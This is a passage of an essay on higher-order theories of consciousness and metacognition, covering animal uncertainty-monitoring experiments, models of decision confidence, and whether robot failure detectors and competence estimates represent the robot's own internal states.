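The distinction matters for testing these theories on machines. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) takes higher-order theory to imply that accurate confidence needs a component that forms a second representation of the system's internal state. It ran the same trained agent with and without such a component, a "self-model", while leaving the part that chooses actions unchanged, and reported that the agent's metacognitive performance depended on the self-model. On Rosenthal's account, this result is about metacognition and doesn't test higher-order awareness. Also, if an agent's confidence signal passes through a component, replacing that component's output with zeros will probably spoil the signal, whatever the component represents.

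### HOT-2, an indicator for machines

In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues turned several scientific theories of consciousness into a list of properties to look for in AI systems. One of them, HOT-2, is "metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise". It comes from perceptual reality monitoring, so it requires the kind of assessment that Rosenthal distinguishes from higher-order awareness. A system could therefore have HOT-2 and still lack what Rosenthal's theory requires.

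HOT-2 also covers only part of the theory it comes from, since it leaves out the effect on beliefs, which a related indicator, HOT-3, includes. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes HOT-3 as requiring a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, which updates its beliefs through metacognitive monitoring. The study looked for HOT-3 in language models by treating certain internal states as beliefs. It found that the models form and update these states, "potentially" through metacognitive monitoring, but it does not judge whether the models are conscious.

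Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. Their method assumes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) note that this view is popular among computer scientists but far from universal. Their own model lets users vary such assumptions. Its illustrative probabilities that current language models have a capacity for consciousness range from below 1% to about 80%. They warn against treating this as a measured range. The spread comes as much from which theory the user favours as from the evidence about the models.

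### Self-monitoring in Dehaene, Lau and Kouider

Dehaene and colleagues argue that the word "consciousness" covers two kinds of computation. The first, C1, makes information available throughout the system, so that it can guide action, memory and speech. The second, C2, is self-monitoring, in which a system obtains information about itself. They maintain that either can occur without the other. The typist's unnoticed mistake is an example of C2 without C1, and a vivid false memory, which a person can report but can't evaluate properly, is an example of C1 without C2.

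Their main illustration is a car that is running out of fuel. In an ordinary car the warning light comes on and nothing else changes, so the car drives past petrol stations that are on its own map. With C1, the rest of the car's software would get the information and could respond. With C2, the car would also have something very close to competency self-assessment, because it would keep a list of its subprograms, estimate how likely each is to succeed at various tasks, and update the estimates when a part fails.

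However, C2 is much broader than higher-order representation. It includes information about the body's position and, in the car's case, its location and fuel consumption, none of which is information about a representation. It also includes information about whether one perceives something or has just made an error, which is closer to what higher-order theories need. A system could therefore have a good deal of C2 without representing any of its own representations.

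In 2017, Dehaene and colleagues thought that most machine-learning systems had no self-monitoring, which they called C2. The exceptions they listed included programs that compute with probabilities and systems in which a second network learns to predict how well the first will perform. Many failure detectors for robots now work in this second way. Dehaene's group expected a machine with both C2 and C1, the global availability of information, to behave as though it were conscious. It would know that it was seeing something, express confidence in what it saw, and perhaps hallucinate when its monitoring broke down.

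Olivia Carter and colleagues objected in a letter to the journal that this left out the real question of whether a machine has experiences. In their view, neither C1 nor C2 is necessary or sufficient for that. They added that many AI systems already had versions of both, so anyone who treats these as strong evidence would have to accept that some machines are already conscious. Dehaene and colleagues replied that calling the two insufficient assumes the point in dispute. They noted that disorders that impair experience, such as blindsight and psychosis, also disrupt aspects of both, and said that the two might give a machine real subjectivity "if jointly and correctly implemented". The medical evidence is only a correlation in human brains, so it can't settle what would happen in a machine. But the reply does imply that, under their theory, self-monitoring alone isn't enough.

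### Representing one's own uncertainty

A system can be uncertain without representing that it is uncertain. Peters and Azimi Asrari show why this is hard to test with the example of brain-scanning methods that estimate how uncertain a person's visual cortex is about a feature such as the tilt of a pattern. People's judgments vary more when the estimated uncertainty is higher. The developers of these methods took this as a sign that people monitor their own uncertainty, but Peters and Azimi Asrari reply that it shows only that the uncertainty affects decisions. Similarly, a blurred photograph makes people's guesses about it less consistent, whether or not anyone notices the blur.

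They propose that the brain represents its own uncertainty in three forms, corresponding to the parts of Bayes' rule:

p(uncertainty | estimate) ∝ p(estimate | uncertainty) × p(uncertainty).

The *likelihood-like* representation is an estimate of how noisy a perception is at this moment. The *prior-like* representation is an expectation, learned from experience, of how noisy such perceptions usually are. The *posterior-like* representation combines the two, and people draw on it when they report their confidence.

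Peters and a colleague found in 2022 that mistaken expectations about one's own errors could explain why people's confidence at the edge of vision doesn't match their accuracy. Suppose someone's judgments of position there are usually off by 4 degrees, and a momentary estimate puts the current error at 2 degrees. If the brain gives the two equal weight, it estimates an error of 3 degrees. If it had wrongly learned to expect an error of only 2 degrees, it would estimate 2, and the person would be more confident.

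All three forms are higher-order by definition, because each is about the noise in another representation. The expectations are the least understood. To study them, Peters and Azimi Asrari trained an AI model on scans of people who were learning to produce a particular pattern of brain activity from feedback alone. What the model learned about the noise accounted for some of the differences in how well people did. The method assumes that people solve this task by reducing noise in their own brain activity, so the result is indirect evidence at best.

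A robot's confidence report alone is not enough to establish whether a higher-order representation underlies it. Philosophers disagree about what would make an internal signal represent uncertainty rather than merely be affected by it.

### Whether the line between the theories still holds

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the distinction between first-order and higher-order theories has become too blurred to be useful. He gave two reasons in *Theories of consciousness*, a seminar for Consciousness Club Tokyo (2022). The first concerns the *global workspace*, the mechanism for sharing information that C1 describes and the basis of a leading first-order theory. Nicholas Shea and Chris Frith argue that the workspace can work well only with some form of metacognition. The second is that perceptual reality monitoring counts as a higher-order theory, even though the monitoring it describes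 only gives sensory content a time and marks it as reliable, without representing that content again.

Birch has a point that first-order and higher-order theories have become close. Some first-order theorists hold that a perception is conscious when it is available to belief, and Lau's discriminator is a mechanism for selecting which perceptions become available. But Michel calls the discriminator's output higher-order because it contains a pointer to another internal state. Whether Lau's theory is higher-order then depends on whether the pointer is really about the signal or just lets it through.

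The answer also affects which creatures might be conscious. Birch suggests that reality monitoring could be more widespread among animals than a global workspace. If so, people may be wrong to assume that higher-order theories allow for fewer conscious animals because they seem to demand more.

### Objections and replies

If the higher-order state is separate from the perception, it could misrepresent the perception or even represent one that doesn't exist. Ned Block and Joseph Levine, among others, see this as a serious fault. Rosenthal replies that such mismatches do happen. In change blindness, people don't notice an obvious change in a picture and still seem to see the old version, although their visual system has registered the new one. Lau and Brown discuss cases in which people seem to have experiences although the relevant first-order representations are missing or too weak to account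 for them. They argue that these cases are a bigger problem for first-order theories, which can't explain the experience any other way. Their argument depends on showing that the first-order activity really is too weak.

Another objection is that higher-order states lead to a regress, because each would need a further state to make it conscious. Most of the theories avoid this by letting the higher-order state be unconscious. Rosenthal gives a similar answer to critics who find his theory too intellectual, but it is less convincing there because even an unconscious thought requires concepts. Fleming and Lau's versions are less open to this criticism because they require only simple monitoring.

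That simplicity also raises the opposite objection. Doerig and colleagues ask whether a very small network might meet a theory's conditions, and what the theory implies for systems quite unlike brains. *Higher-order theories do just fine* defends perceptual reality monitoring on both counts. Michel's account suggests one possible defence, that a tiny network might separate signal from noise but would have no general belief system for the result to act on. Proponents would then have to explain how general the belief system must be.

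According to Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, higher-order theorists must also say whether representing a state again is enough for experience or only makes reports possible. Fleming's model explains reports and is compatible with either answer.

### Whether to build such features into machines

The advice against building conscious machines is mostly about suffering. Chandaria and colleagues report the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's argument that conscious AI systems might be able to suffer, and that the amount of suffering could be enormous because software can be copied and run at high speed. This argument about conscious machines counts against self-monitoring only to the extent that self-monitoring makes consciousness more likely, which is plausible if Lau's theory is right and much less so if Rosenthal's is. Other researchers want machines to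 have more metacognition. *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (2021) suggests that metacognition could help AI learn very large problems from few examples, and speculates that the resulting systems would also be conscious. Avoiding every feature on the indicator lists could also limit what machines can do, because Chandaria and colleagues find that the features overlap closely with what general intelligence needs. A robot might lose the ability to recognise when its own perception is unreliable, which is one of the things its supervisors most need to know.

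## How philosophers and animal researchers separate self-monitoring from prediction

An animal can't say how sure it is, so researchers infer its confidence from what it does. In the usual experiment, an animal gets a good reward for a correct answer, but it can decline any trial for something safer, such as a smaller but certain reward. If it mostly declines trials it would have failed, it behaves as though it knows its own limits. Smith and colleagues published the first such study, with a dolphin, in 1995. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about whether these animals monitor their own minds or only predict what will happen to them.

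### Declining hard trials

Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, describes the dolphin's task. The dolphin heard a tone and had to press the left paddle if it was 2,100 hertz, or the right paddle if it was between 1,200 and 2,099 hertz. The closer a low tone was to 2,100 hertz, the more often the dolphin got it wrong. Smith and colleagues then added a third paddle, and pressing it replaced the current trial with an easy one at 1,200 hertz. The dolphin seldom used this paddle after very low tones and used it more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz.

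Researchers have since given animals a similar option in tests of vision, timing, memory and quantity, according to *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*. Monkeys and rats have used it well, but pigeons haven't done so reliably.

Hampton's own study, from 2001, tested whether rhesus monkeys know when they have forgotten something. Each trial went as follows.

1. The monkey saw a picture.
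2. The picture disappeared for a delay long enough to make the monkey forget it on some trials.
3. On some trials, the monkey then chose between taking a memory test and declining it. On others, it had to take the test.
4. In the test, it had to pick out the original picture. A correct choice earned a favourite food and an error earned nothing. Declining earned a less attractive food for certain.

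A monkey that values the favourite food twice as much as the other should take the test only when its chance of being right is above 50%, so it needs some indication of that chance on each trial. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. They declined more often after longer delays, and when Hampton left out the picture, they declined the great majority of tests.

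### Rival explanations

An animal's success at declining hard trials does not show how it identifies them. Hampton distinguishes private mechanisms, which use information only the animal has, from public ones, which use information available to any observer. For example, people have to search their own memory to know whether they remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. But they canj­udge from their general expertise whether they could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, and a friend could judge this equally well. An animal might likewise rely on public information, and Hampton considers three ways it could do this.

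Tones near 2,100 hertz rarely earned the dolphin a reward, so it may have learned to treat them as a cue to decline the trial. Researchers could test this by moving the task to a new range, with 3,100 hertz as the target. A dolphin that recognised its own uncertainty should decline the hard trials immediately, while one that relied on particular tones would first have to learn which new tones to decline.

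The dolphin wavered when a tone was close to the target. Wavering may result directly from having no clear answer, without any awareness of uncertainty, and the dolphin could have learned to use its wavering as a cue to press the third paddle. Slow responses could serve as the same kind of cue.

All three paddles were available to the dolphin at once, so the responses competed. The dolphin had a strong tendency to press left or right when it recognised a tone easily, but otherwise neither tendency was strong, and it was more likely to press the third paddle by default.

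The table shows whether Hampton thinks each explanation could account for each of five studies. In the list study, monkeys saw four shapes and then had to indicate whether a test shape had been among them. In the tube study, monkeys could look into tubes for hidden food before choosing one. In the betting study, they bet tokens on an answer they had just given.

| Study | Environment | Own behaviour | Competition |
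|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, tones (1995) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys, lists (1998) | No | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys, tubes (2004) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Monkeys, betting (2007) | No | Possible | No |
| Monkeys, Hampton's memory test (2001) | No | Unlikely | No |

The list study shows why the second column matters. Monkeys remember the first and last shapes best, and they declined more tests on the middle ones. This looks like knowledge of their own memory, since nothing about a shape indicated its place in the list. But one monkey, Baker, also declined many tests with shapes that hadn't been in the list, although he was very accurate on those. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow on these trials, which would indicate that he was using his slowness as a cue even when it was misleading.

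Hampton's memory test avoids most of these problems because the monkeys had to decide before they saw the test, and the pictures changed every day. A monkey might still have based its decision on its posture or general alertness. Hampton tentatively concludes that introspection is the most likely explanation, but only by ruling out the alternatives he lists, and that list may be incomplete. The introspection could also be very simple, with the monkey detecting that it has some memory but not being aware of what the memory is about.

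Later researchers have tightened the controls. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* varied how much effort it took to look for hidden food. The nine monkeys looked mainly when they didn't know where the food was. When looking took more effort, five of them looked less when they didn't need to but kept looking when they did, although the change was statistically significant in only three. A fixed habit of looking would not produce this pattern. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, most researchers agree that simple associative learning can't explain all the results, but no current type of experiment rules out every non-metacognitive explanation.

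The line between public and private cues is also less clear than it seems. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* points out that an observer can see a chimpanzee waver, although only the chimpanzee can feel itself wavering.

### Predicting a bad outcome

Peter Carruthers accepts that monkeys make flexible decisions and, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, endorses criticism of purely associative explanations. But he doesn't think an animal has to represent its own mind to decline a trial. *Comparative Metacognition* (Carruthers and Williams, 2019) offers a simpler account. On this account, a monkey choosing the longer of two lines imagines giving each answer and foresees that neither is likely to earn food. It also foresees the dull pause that follows an error. Declining leads straight to the next trial, so it feels like the better option. The monkey predicts what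 will happen if it acts, and it doesn't need a thought such as "I am uncertain which line is longer".

Carruthers and Williams argue that a metacognitive process must be *about* another mental process, and that controlling that process isn't enough. Attention, for example, controls perception, but nobody calls it metacognition. The animal must represent its own uncertainty, but it can do so crudely, without having a concept of uncertainty. Similarly, someone who sees a dark shape in the forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" can be thinking about a bear without knowing that it is a bear.

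Capuchins show metacognitive behavior much less readily than rhesus monkeys (Hampton, 2019). Carruthers and a colleague suggested in 2012 that capuchins might just be less sensitive to risk. The original task had two possible answers, so a capuchin that guessed would be right half the time. When researchers offered six answers, so that a guess would be right only one time in six, capuchins began to decline hard trials. This confirms that risk affects whether capuchins decline a trial. It doesn't show that risk is all they represent, because an animal that monitored its own uncertainty would also have more reason to decline when a guess was less likely to be right.

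Carruthers and Williams also cite experiments in which people did a task modelled on the animal ones and separately stated their confidence in words. Performance on the two was almost uncorrelated. Autistic participants did as well as others on the animal-style task but were worse at judging their confidence, an ability that was related to how well people understood other minds. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, which used a version of the monkeys' betting task, argues that if people can solve such tasks without metacognition, monkeys might too. But the low correlation could also mean that people have two separate kinds of metacognition, as Carruthers and Williams admit, or that one of the tests measures individual differences poorly.

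Carruthers argues that an animal can search for information without any belief about its own ignorance. A monkey that looks into a tube before choosing seems to know that it doesn't know where the food is, but on his account curiosity can make it look. He describes curiosity as a feeling whose content is a question about the world, such as "where is the food?"

### Feelings produced by one's own thinking

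Joëlle Proust agrees that animals needn't represent their mental states as mental states, but thinks they still monitor themselves. She calls this ability *procedural metacognition* in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019). An attempt to remember has features of its own, such as how quickly an answer comes, how long the search lasts and how many alternatives come up. The brain learns from experience which of these features go with success. It then produces a feeling of ease or difficulty, which guides the decision to continue or give up.

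In *How does metacognition work?*, Proust argues that the brain can predict success from how its own activity unfolds, without inspecting any mental content. The resulting feeling is closer to "this is difficult" than to "I am bad at this". For example, a monkey could decline a memory test because it was slow to recall the picture, regardless of what the picture showed.

Proust's evidence includes an experiment by Kepecs and colleagues, in which rats had to identify the main component of a mixture of smells. The reward for a correct answer came several seconds later, and a rat could give up waiting and start a new trial. Even for the same mixture, the rats' willingness to wait differed between correct and incorrect choices. The activity of about 20% of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted whether the rat had chosen correctly.

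This rules out a fixed association between each mixture and its reward, but not Carruthers's explanation. The same mixture may smell clearer on one trial than on another, and a rat could predict the reward from how clear the mixture smells.

In another study, monkeys collected tokens for classifying patterns and lost all of them if they made a mistake. Before answering, they could cash in their tokens, but this caused a pause. They did this mainly when they were unsure, which Proust takes as evidence that they combined their uncertainty with the possible loss. But a direct estimate of risk would also combine these, since risk depends on both the chance of failure and how much would be lost.

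Part of the disagreement between Proust and Carruthers is about the word "metacognition". Proust objects that defining it as thought about thought settles a scientific question by definition. They also disagree in substance about whether using information from one's own processing is enough for self-monitoring. Carruthers could accept Proust's account of where the feeling of difficulty comes from and still maintain that the feeling represents the task as risky.

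### What a prediction error represents

Nicholas Shea argues that at least one simple signal in the brain represents the brain's own representations. *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational* (Shea 2012, published in *Noûs* in 2014) begins with a test for such signals. A signal passes if its correctness depends on the content of another representation. A 2014 blog post about the paper, with the same title, illustrates the test with a price tag. The remark that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is about a representation but not its content, while the remark that the price is lower than last week's is about the content.

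The next step is a theory of how animals learn from rewards. In the standard formula, which de Font Reaulx gives in a set of slides, the *reward prediction error* is

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s),

where V(s) is the reward that the animal expected in its earlier situation, r is the reward it has just received, and V(s′) is what it expects from its new situation. For example, a mouse hears an unfamiliar sound and then finds cheese worth 1. It had expected nothing and expects nothing more, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The mouse raises V for the sound, and next time the sound will lead it to expect something good.

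Recordings from monkeys fit this formula. Certain neurons that release dopamine fire more when juice arrives unexpectedly. If a light always comes a second before the juice, they fire at the light and not at the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, their firing drops. They seem to signal the difference between expected and actual reward rather than the reward itself.

Shea concludes that the signal has two kinds of content. It indicates that the animal's stored estimate of a reward differs from the reward it has just received, and by how much. It also works as an instruction to raise or lower that estimate in proportion. Both kinds concern the content of another representation, so the signal passes the test even though it involves no concept of a mind.

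Shea also considers deflationary readings, which try to explain such a signal without representations of representations. The obvious one is that the dopamine signal is only about the world and means "this reward is bigger than average". This reading has trouble when the animal's estimate is wrong. Suppose a lever gives 6 crumbs on average, but after some bad luck a mouse expects only 4, and it now gets 5. A signal about the average reward should be 5 − 6 = −1, but the actual signal is 5 − 4 = +1. This is false as a statement about the lever but true as a statement about the mouse's estimate, and it moves the estimate in the right direction. The example supports Shea's view that the signal's content depends on its use, which is to correct the estimate.

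A more careful critic could say that the signal means "one crumb more than four". The stored estimate would then supply the number four without being what the signal is about. Carruthers and Williams similarly say that attention compares the contents of perceptions and memories without representing them as mental states. Which reading is right depends on whether a signal's use is enough to determine what it represents, and recordings of dopamine neurons can't settle that. The later paper *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* supports Shea's reading. It describes the error signal as indicating that a stored estimate is inaccurate, and extends the idea to theories in which the whole brain works by correcting predictions.

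If Shea is right, representations of representations are common, because reward prediction errors occur in rodents and perhaps in insects. Having such a signal would therefore be weak evidence of the kind of awareness that higher-order theories of consciousness describe.

Surprisingly, Proust's feelings of difficulty don't pass Shea's test when they are based on how quickly a memory comes back, because that speed is a fact about the representation, not its content. But Shea offers the test only as a sufficient condition, so such feelings might still count as higher-order in the broader sense that Peters and Azimi Asrari use.

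### Confidence from one reading or two

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) mathematically compares several ways a person could compute the probability that a decision they just made is correct.

Suppose dots on a screen drift left (−1) or right (+1), equally often. The person's brain gets a noisy reading X, which is on average −1 or +1 with a standard deviation of 1. The person answers "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise. In the *first-order* model, confidence comes from the same reading:

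P(right | X) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2X)).

On one trial, the dots drift left but the reading is 0.2. The person wrongly answers "right", with a confidence of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.4)), or 60%. Any reading that favoured "left" would have led the person to answer "left", so first-order confidence can never fall below 50%, and the person can feel unsure but never conclude that they have made a mistake.

In the *second-order* model, the brain judges confidence from a second reading that is partly independent of the one behind the decision. The confidence system can't access the decision reading directly. Suppose the second reading also has a standard deviation of 1, has a correlation of 0.6 with the first, and is −1 on this trial. The calculation has three steps.

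1. The reading of −1 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely if the dots drift left as if they drift right.
2. The answer "right" is also evidence, because it reveals something about the hidden first reading. Given a second reading of −1, the person would answer "right" about 40% of the time if the dots drifted right, and 11% of the time if they drifted left. This favours "right" by a factor of about 3.8.
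3. The odds in favour of "left" are therefore 7.4 ÷ 3.8, or about 1.9 to 1. Confidence in the answer "right" is 34%.

Since this is below 50%, the person can tell that they have probably made an error. They need some separate evidence for this, because if the two readings were always identical, the second-order model would give the same result as the first-order one and the error would go unnoticed. So when the second reading is as precise as the first, a closer link between the two systems makes errors harder to detect.

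A simpler way to get separate evidence is to keep looking after answering. In Fleming and Daw's *postdecisional* model, the person adds this new evidence to the original reading. The table compares the three models on the same error.

| Model | Evidence used | Confidence in "right" |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | The original reading, 0.2 | 60% |
| Postdecisional | The original reading and a new, independent one, −1 | 17% |
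| Second-order | A separate, correlated reading, −1, and the person's own answer | 34% |

Detecting an error therefore doesn't prove self-monitoring, because in the postdecisional model, further information about the dots is enough to detect one. Only the second-order model includes an inference about how the person reached the decision. It is also the only one that predicts that giving an answer should change people's confidence even if they see nothing new.

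Some evidence supports this. In one experiment, people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when they rated it after answering rather than before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* found a similar improvement in two experiments. The model also predicts lower confidence after answering, which appeared clearly in only one of those experiments.

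Fleming and Daw point out that the second-order calculation is the same one an observer would use to judge somebody else's answer. This fits Carruthers's view that people understand their own minds by applying to themselves the abilities they use to understand others. But Fleming and Daw's model describes what the brain computes, not how. A brain could also learn from experience how often each combination of reading and answer turned out to be correct, without representing the hidden reading.

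### Four tests

The animal experiments and the philosophical dispute suggest four questions to ask about any system's estimate of its own performance.

1. **What information does the estimate draw on?** If an observer could do as well using only the stimulus and the animal's visible behaviour, there is no need to suppose that the animal has access to its own internal states. Hampton's controls apply this test. But private information isn't enough to establish self-monitoring, since Carruthers's monkey may predict a bad outcome from how unclear the lines look to it.

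2. **Does the estimate change when the system changes and the world doesn't?** Fleming and colleagues used magnetic pulses to stimulate the part of the brain that prepares movements while people judged faint images. Pulses that conflicted with a person's response lowered confidence in correct answers, and pulses that matched it raised confidence, while accuracy stayed the same. An estimate that never responds to internal changes isn't monitoring the system. However, a good forecast of success should also change when the system becomes better or worse at the task, so a purely world-directed forecast can pass this test.

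3. **Can damage impair the estimate but not the performance?** When researchers temporarily shut down part of the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, monkeys declined more trials but made their judgments as accurately as before. People with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex can perform normally on a visual task while their confidence matches their accuracy less well. Such cases are good evidence of a separate mechanism, though that mechanism might still be predicting outcomes.

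4. **What would make the estimate incorrect?** Suppose a monkey has forgotten a picture but takes the test and guesses correctly. A prediction that it would get no food was wrong, while a representation of its memory as weak was right. The way the estimate changes with experience may help to distinguish the two. If lucky guesses make the monkey more confident the next time its memory is equally weak, its estimate is probably tracking rewards. If its confidence continues to follow the state of its memory however the guesses turn out, there is a better case that the estimate is about the memory.

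## Whether robot competence models are about the robot or about the world

Most estimates of a robot's competence are forecasts of events, such as a truck arriving or a mug ending up on a plate. Some assess a part of the agent, such as its policy or its model of the roads. Few concern whether one of the system's own representations is correct, and only those could count as higher-order.

Peters and Azimi Asrari argue that a complete explanation of a confidence report has to cover what information goes in, how the system combines it, how many dimensions the result has, and what rule turns the result into a report. Research on people has mostly covered how the brain combines the information. Robots are easier to study than monkeys in this respect, because engineers can look up all four in the code. People can therefore agree on every detail of how a robot computes its confidence and still disagree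 about what the number represents, because they disagree about what gives an internal state its meaning.

### Applying the tests

The table applies the four tests from the animal research to nine estimates.

| Estimate | Information used | Changes if only the robot changes? | Can fail while performance stays the same? | Incorrect if | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | Policy and planning model | Yes, if it simulates the new policy | Yes | Rewards differ from the forecast | Future events |
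| Solver quality | Policy, and records of a trusted solver | Yes | Yes | The policy is better or worse than scored | The agent's policy |
| Model validity (surprise index) | Stored predictions and sensor readings | Yes, if the predictions change | Yes | The stored prediction was accurate after all | The agent's model of the world |
| Assumption-alignment tracking | Checker results and past runs | Only for faults like those in its records | Yes | The robot meets a deadline it should have missed, or the reverse | A future event |
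| Predictor of vision errors | Camera image | No, without retraining | Yes | The distance estimate was accurate | A perceptual representation, judged from outside |
| Failure detector on activations | Activations | Usually | Yes | The attempt succeeds | Probably just failure |
| Distance of activations from training data | Activations | Yes | Yes | The activations were ordinary | The policy's internal state, but not its content |
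| Second-level assessment | Features of the first forecast and of the run | Yes, through its inputs | Yes | The first forecast was right when scored as wrong, or the reverse | A representation (strong candidate) |
| Language model's confidence in its report | Unknown mix of image, text and log | Untested | Unknown | The report was true when rated false, or the reverse | A representation (strong candidate), but perhaps only in form |

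The damage test hardly distinguishes between these systems, because most robot estimators pass it simply by being separate programs that an engineer added. If someone deleted the failure detector, the arm would move exactly as before. The test is informative for animals because a selective impairment in a monkey, for example, reveals something about how the brain is organised.

### What the planning scores assess

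Israelsen and colleagues distinguish *what* an agent achieves from *how* it achieves it. The outcome score covers what the truck achieves, and the other four factors cover how.

The outcome score depends on the agent, because the software simulates its own policy in its own planning model. But the score is about the rewards the delivery will earn. Similarly, someone who uses a map to estimate how long a walk will take is thinking about the walk, even though a mistake on the map would make the estimate wrong.

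Solver quality, by contrast, is self-directed, because the score compares the truck's policy with a trusted solver's. If the truck plans badly but arrives safely because the gang's motorcycles break down, the safe arrival doesn't make a low score wrong. The score isn't clearly higher-order, though, since a policy is a rule for choosing moves and may not represent anything.

Model validity has a better claim to be about the robot, because assessing it means assessing a representation, the truck's transition model of how the truck and the gang move. The surprise index, the nearest thing to a working measure of model validity, resembles the brain's reward prediction errors. Both compare a stored prediction with what happens and can prompt a correction. Anyone who accepts Shea's argument that reward prediction errors are metarepresentations should probably accept that the surprise index is one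 too. A critic could reply in both cases that the signal means only "this is unusual".

Assumption-alignment tracking (AAT) is about both the robot and the world. Some of its checkers assess the robot's camera or wheels, but its final output is the probability that the robot will finish its task before a deadline.

### Detectors that read activations

A detector can use a robot's internal states without being about them. *SAFE* reads the last layer of a vision-language-action model, but it learns only from whether each attempt succeeded or failed. Suppose one attempt fails because the network misjudged where a pot was, and another because the handle was greasy. Training raises the failure score in both cases and doesn't require the detector to distinguish them. Failed attempts at different tasks also share a "failure zone", which is consistent with the detector responding to failure in general.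 So describing *SAFE* as a detector of failing attempts is at least as accurate as describing it as a detector of the network's misperceptions.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure, so it has a different target. One of its two signals measures how far the policy's activations are from those its training data produced, using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each departure relative to the usual spread. If one activation normally varies by about 2 and another by about 10, a departure of 10 counts as five times as large in the first. The calculation also allows for activations that tend to vary together. The other signal measures whether successive plans agree on the steps they both cover.

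A large distance is correct if the activations are unusual, even if the robot then succeeds. So there is a good case that this signal is about the policy's internal state. But it concerns the activation values and not what they represent, so it doesn't meet Shea's sufficient condition for a metarepresentation, although it could count as higher-order on a broader definition.

### Changing the policy but not the scene

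A hypothetical example shows why dependence on the agent isn't enough. A robot tries to lift a glass from a table and succeeds 80% of the time. Engineers then install a new policy that succeeds only half the time, while the glass, the table and the lighting stay the same.

One estimator uses only the camera image. The image hasn't changed, so the estimator still gives a success probability of 0.8, which is now 30 points too high. Another uses the policy's activations and, assuming it works on both policies, gives 0.55, which is only 5 points too high. Over many attempts, the first estimator's average squared error would be 0.34 and the second's about 0.25, the lowest possible for an event with a 50% chance.

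The estimator that reads activations clearly depends on the agent, and a supervisor should prefer it. But the true chance of lifting the glass has also fallen, so any good forecast of that event must fall too. Greasing the glass could have lowered the forecast by the same amount. We would therefore expect the estimate to drop from 0.8 to 0.55 whether it is about the policy or about the glass.

A technician with no access to the activations could do even better. If the technician knows which policy the engineers installed and has seen its record, the right estimate is 0.5. This estimate also depends on the agent, but nobody would call it one of the robot's higher-order representations.

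#### A more informative experiment

Researchers could instead change the success rate and the quality of a representation separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot's estimate of the glass's position is normally off by 5 millimetres and that the robot succeeds 80% of the time.

| Change | Success rate | Position error | Forecast of success should | Estimate of the position's reliability should |
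|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier position estimate, but a wider gripper | 80% | 15 mm | Stay the same | Fall |
| Same position estimate, but an oiled glass | 50% | 5 mm | Fall | Stay the same |

The estimator would first need some experience of each new condition. Otherwise, its forecast of success might fall in the first condition only because the robot hadn't yet learned what the wider gripper could do.

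A detector that learns from success and failure would probably come to ignore the noise in the first condition, because the noise no longer leads to failure. That would be good evidence that the detector represents outcomes. If an estimate kept falling when the position became less reliable, despite many successful lifts, it would more plausibly be about the robot's own perception. The same reasoning applies to the monkey that makes lucky guesses.

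### Estimates that a representation is correct

Cao and colleagues added a second-level assessment to AAT that estimates whether AAT's forecast is right. This assessment is therefore one of the two strongest candidates for a higher-order representation.

The second level receives the same number, 80%, whether AAT gives a 20% or an 80% chance of success. Its other inputs may hint at which outcome AAT forecast, but they don't specify it. The second level's output alone therefore gives little information about whether the robot will succeed, so it is hard to interpret as just another forecast of success.

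An estimate can be about a forecast without using the probability that came with it. For example, someone can judge a weather forecast by how far in advance it was made. The second level's estimate can therefore be about AAT's forecast even though the second level did almost as well on the arm task without AAT's probability. In the charger task, by contrast, leaving out any one of the four inputs reduced the AUROC from 0.939 to between 0.860 and 0.925.

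A better objection is that the robot doesn't do anything with the output. On theories such as Shea's, a signal gets its content partly from how the system uses it. The main reason for saying that the output is about AAT's forecast is that the researchers trained it to predict whether that forecast was right. The case would be stronger if the robot used the output to decide whether to act on the forecast.

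#### Confidence in one's own report

The other strong candidate is the confidence that language models stated in *EmbodiedMonitor*. For progress reports and forecasts, the benchmark defines this confidence as the probability that the model's list of completed requirements exactly matches the true list.

Suppose a robot has to put a key on a table and then sit down. The model forecasts with 90% confidence that the robot will put down the key but not sit. If that happens, the robot has failed the task, but the forecast was right and the high confidence was justified. If the model had instead forecast that the robot would do both, the appropriate confidence would have been at most 10%, although nothing in the room was different. Whether the confidence is correct therefore depends on what the model forecasts.

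However, the model may not need to examine its report to produce this number. If someone asks how sure you are that it is raining, you can answer by looking out of the window again. A model that reports that the key is on the table could likewise get its confidence by estimating from the image how likely the key is to be there. The confidence would be expressed as a statement about the report, even though the processing behind it was about the key. The second-level assessment is less open to this reading, because its inputs don't specify which outcome it would have to estimate.

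People's reports about themselves raise a similar problem. Peters and Azimi Asrari quote a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued that people often describe their own thinking from theories about what would plausibly have influenced them. Such descriptions can be accurate even though nobody has observed the thinking itself. A language model could likewise predict its own errors from general knowledge of what robots tend to get wrong.

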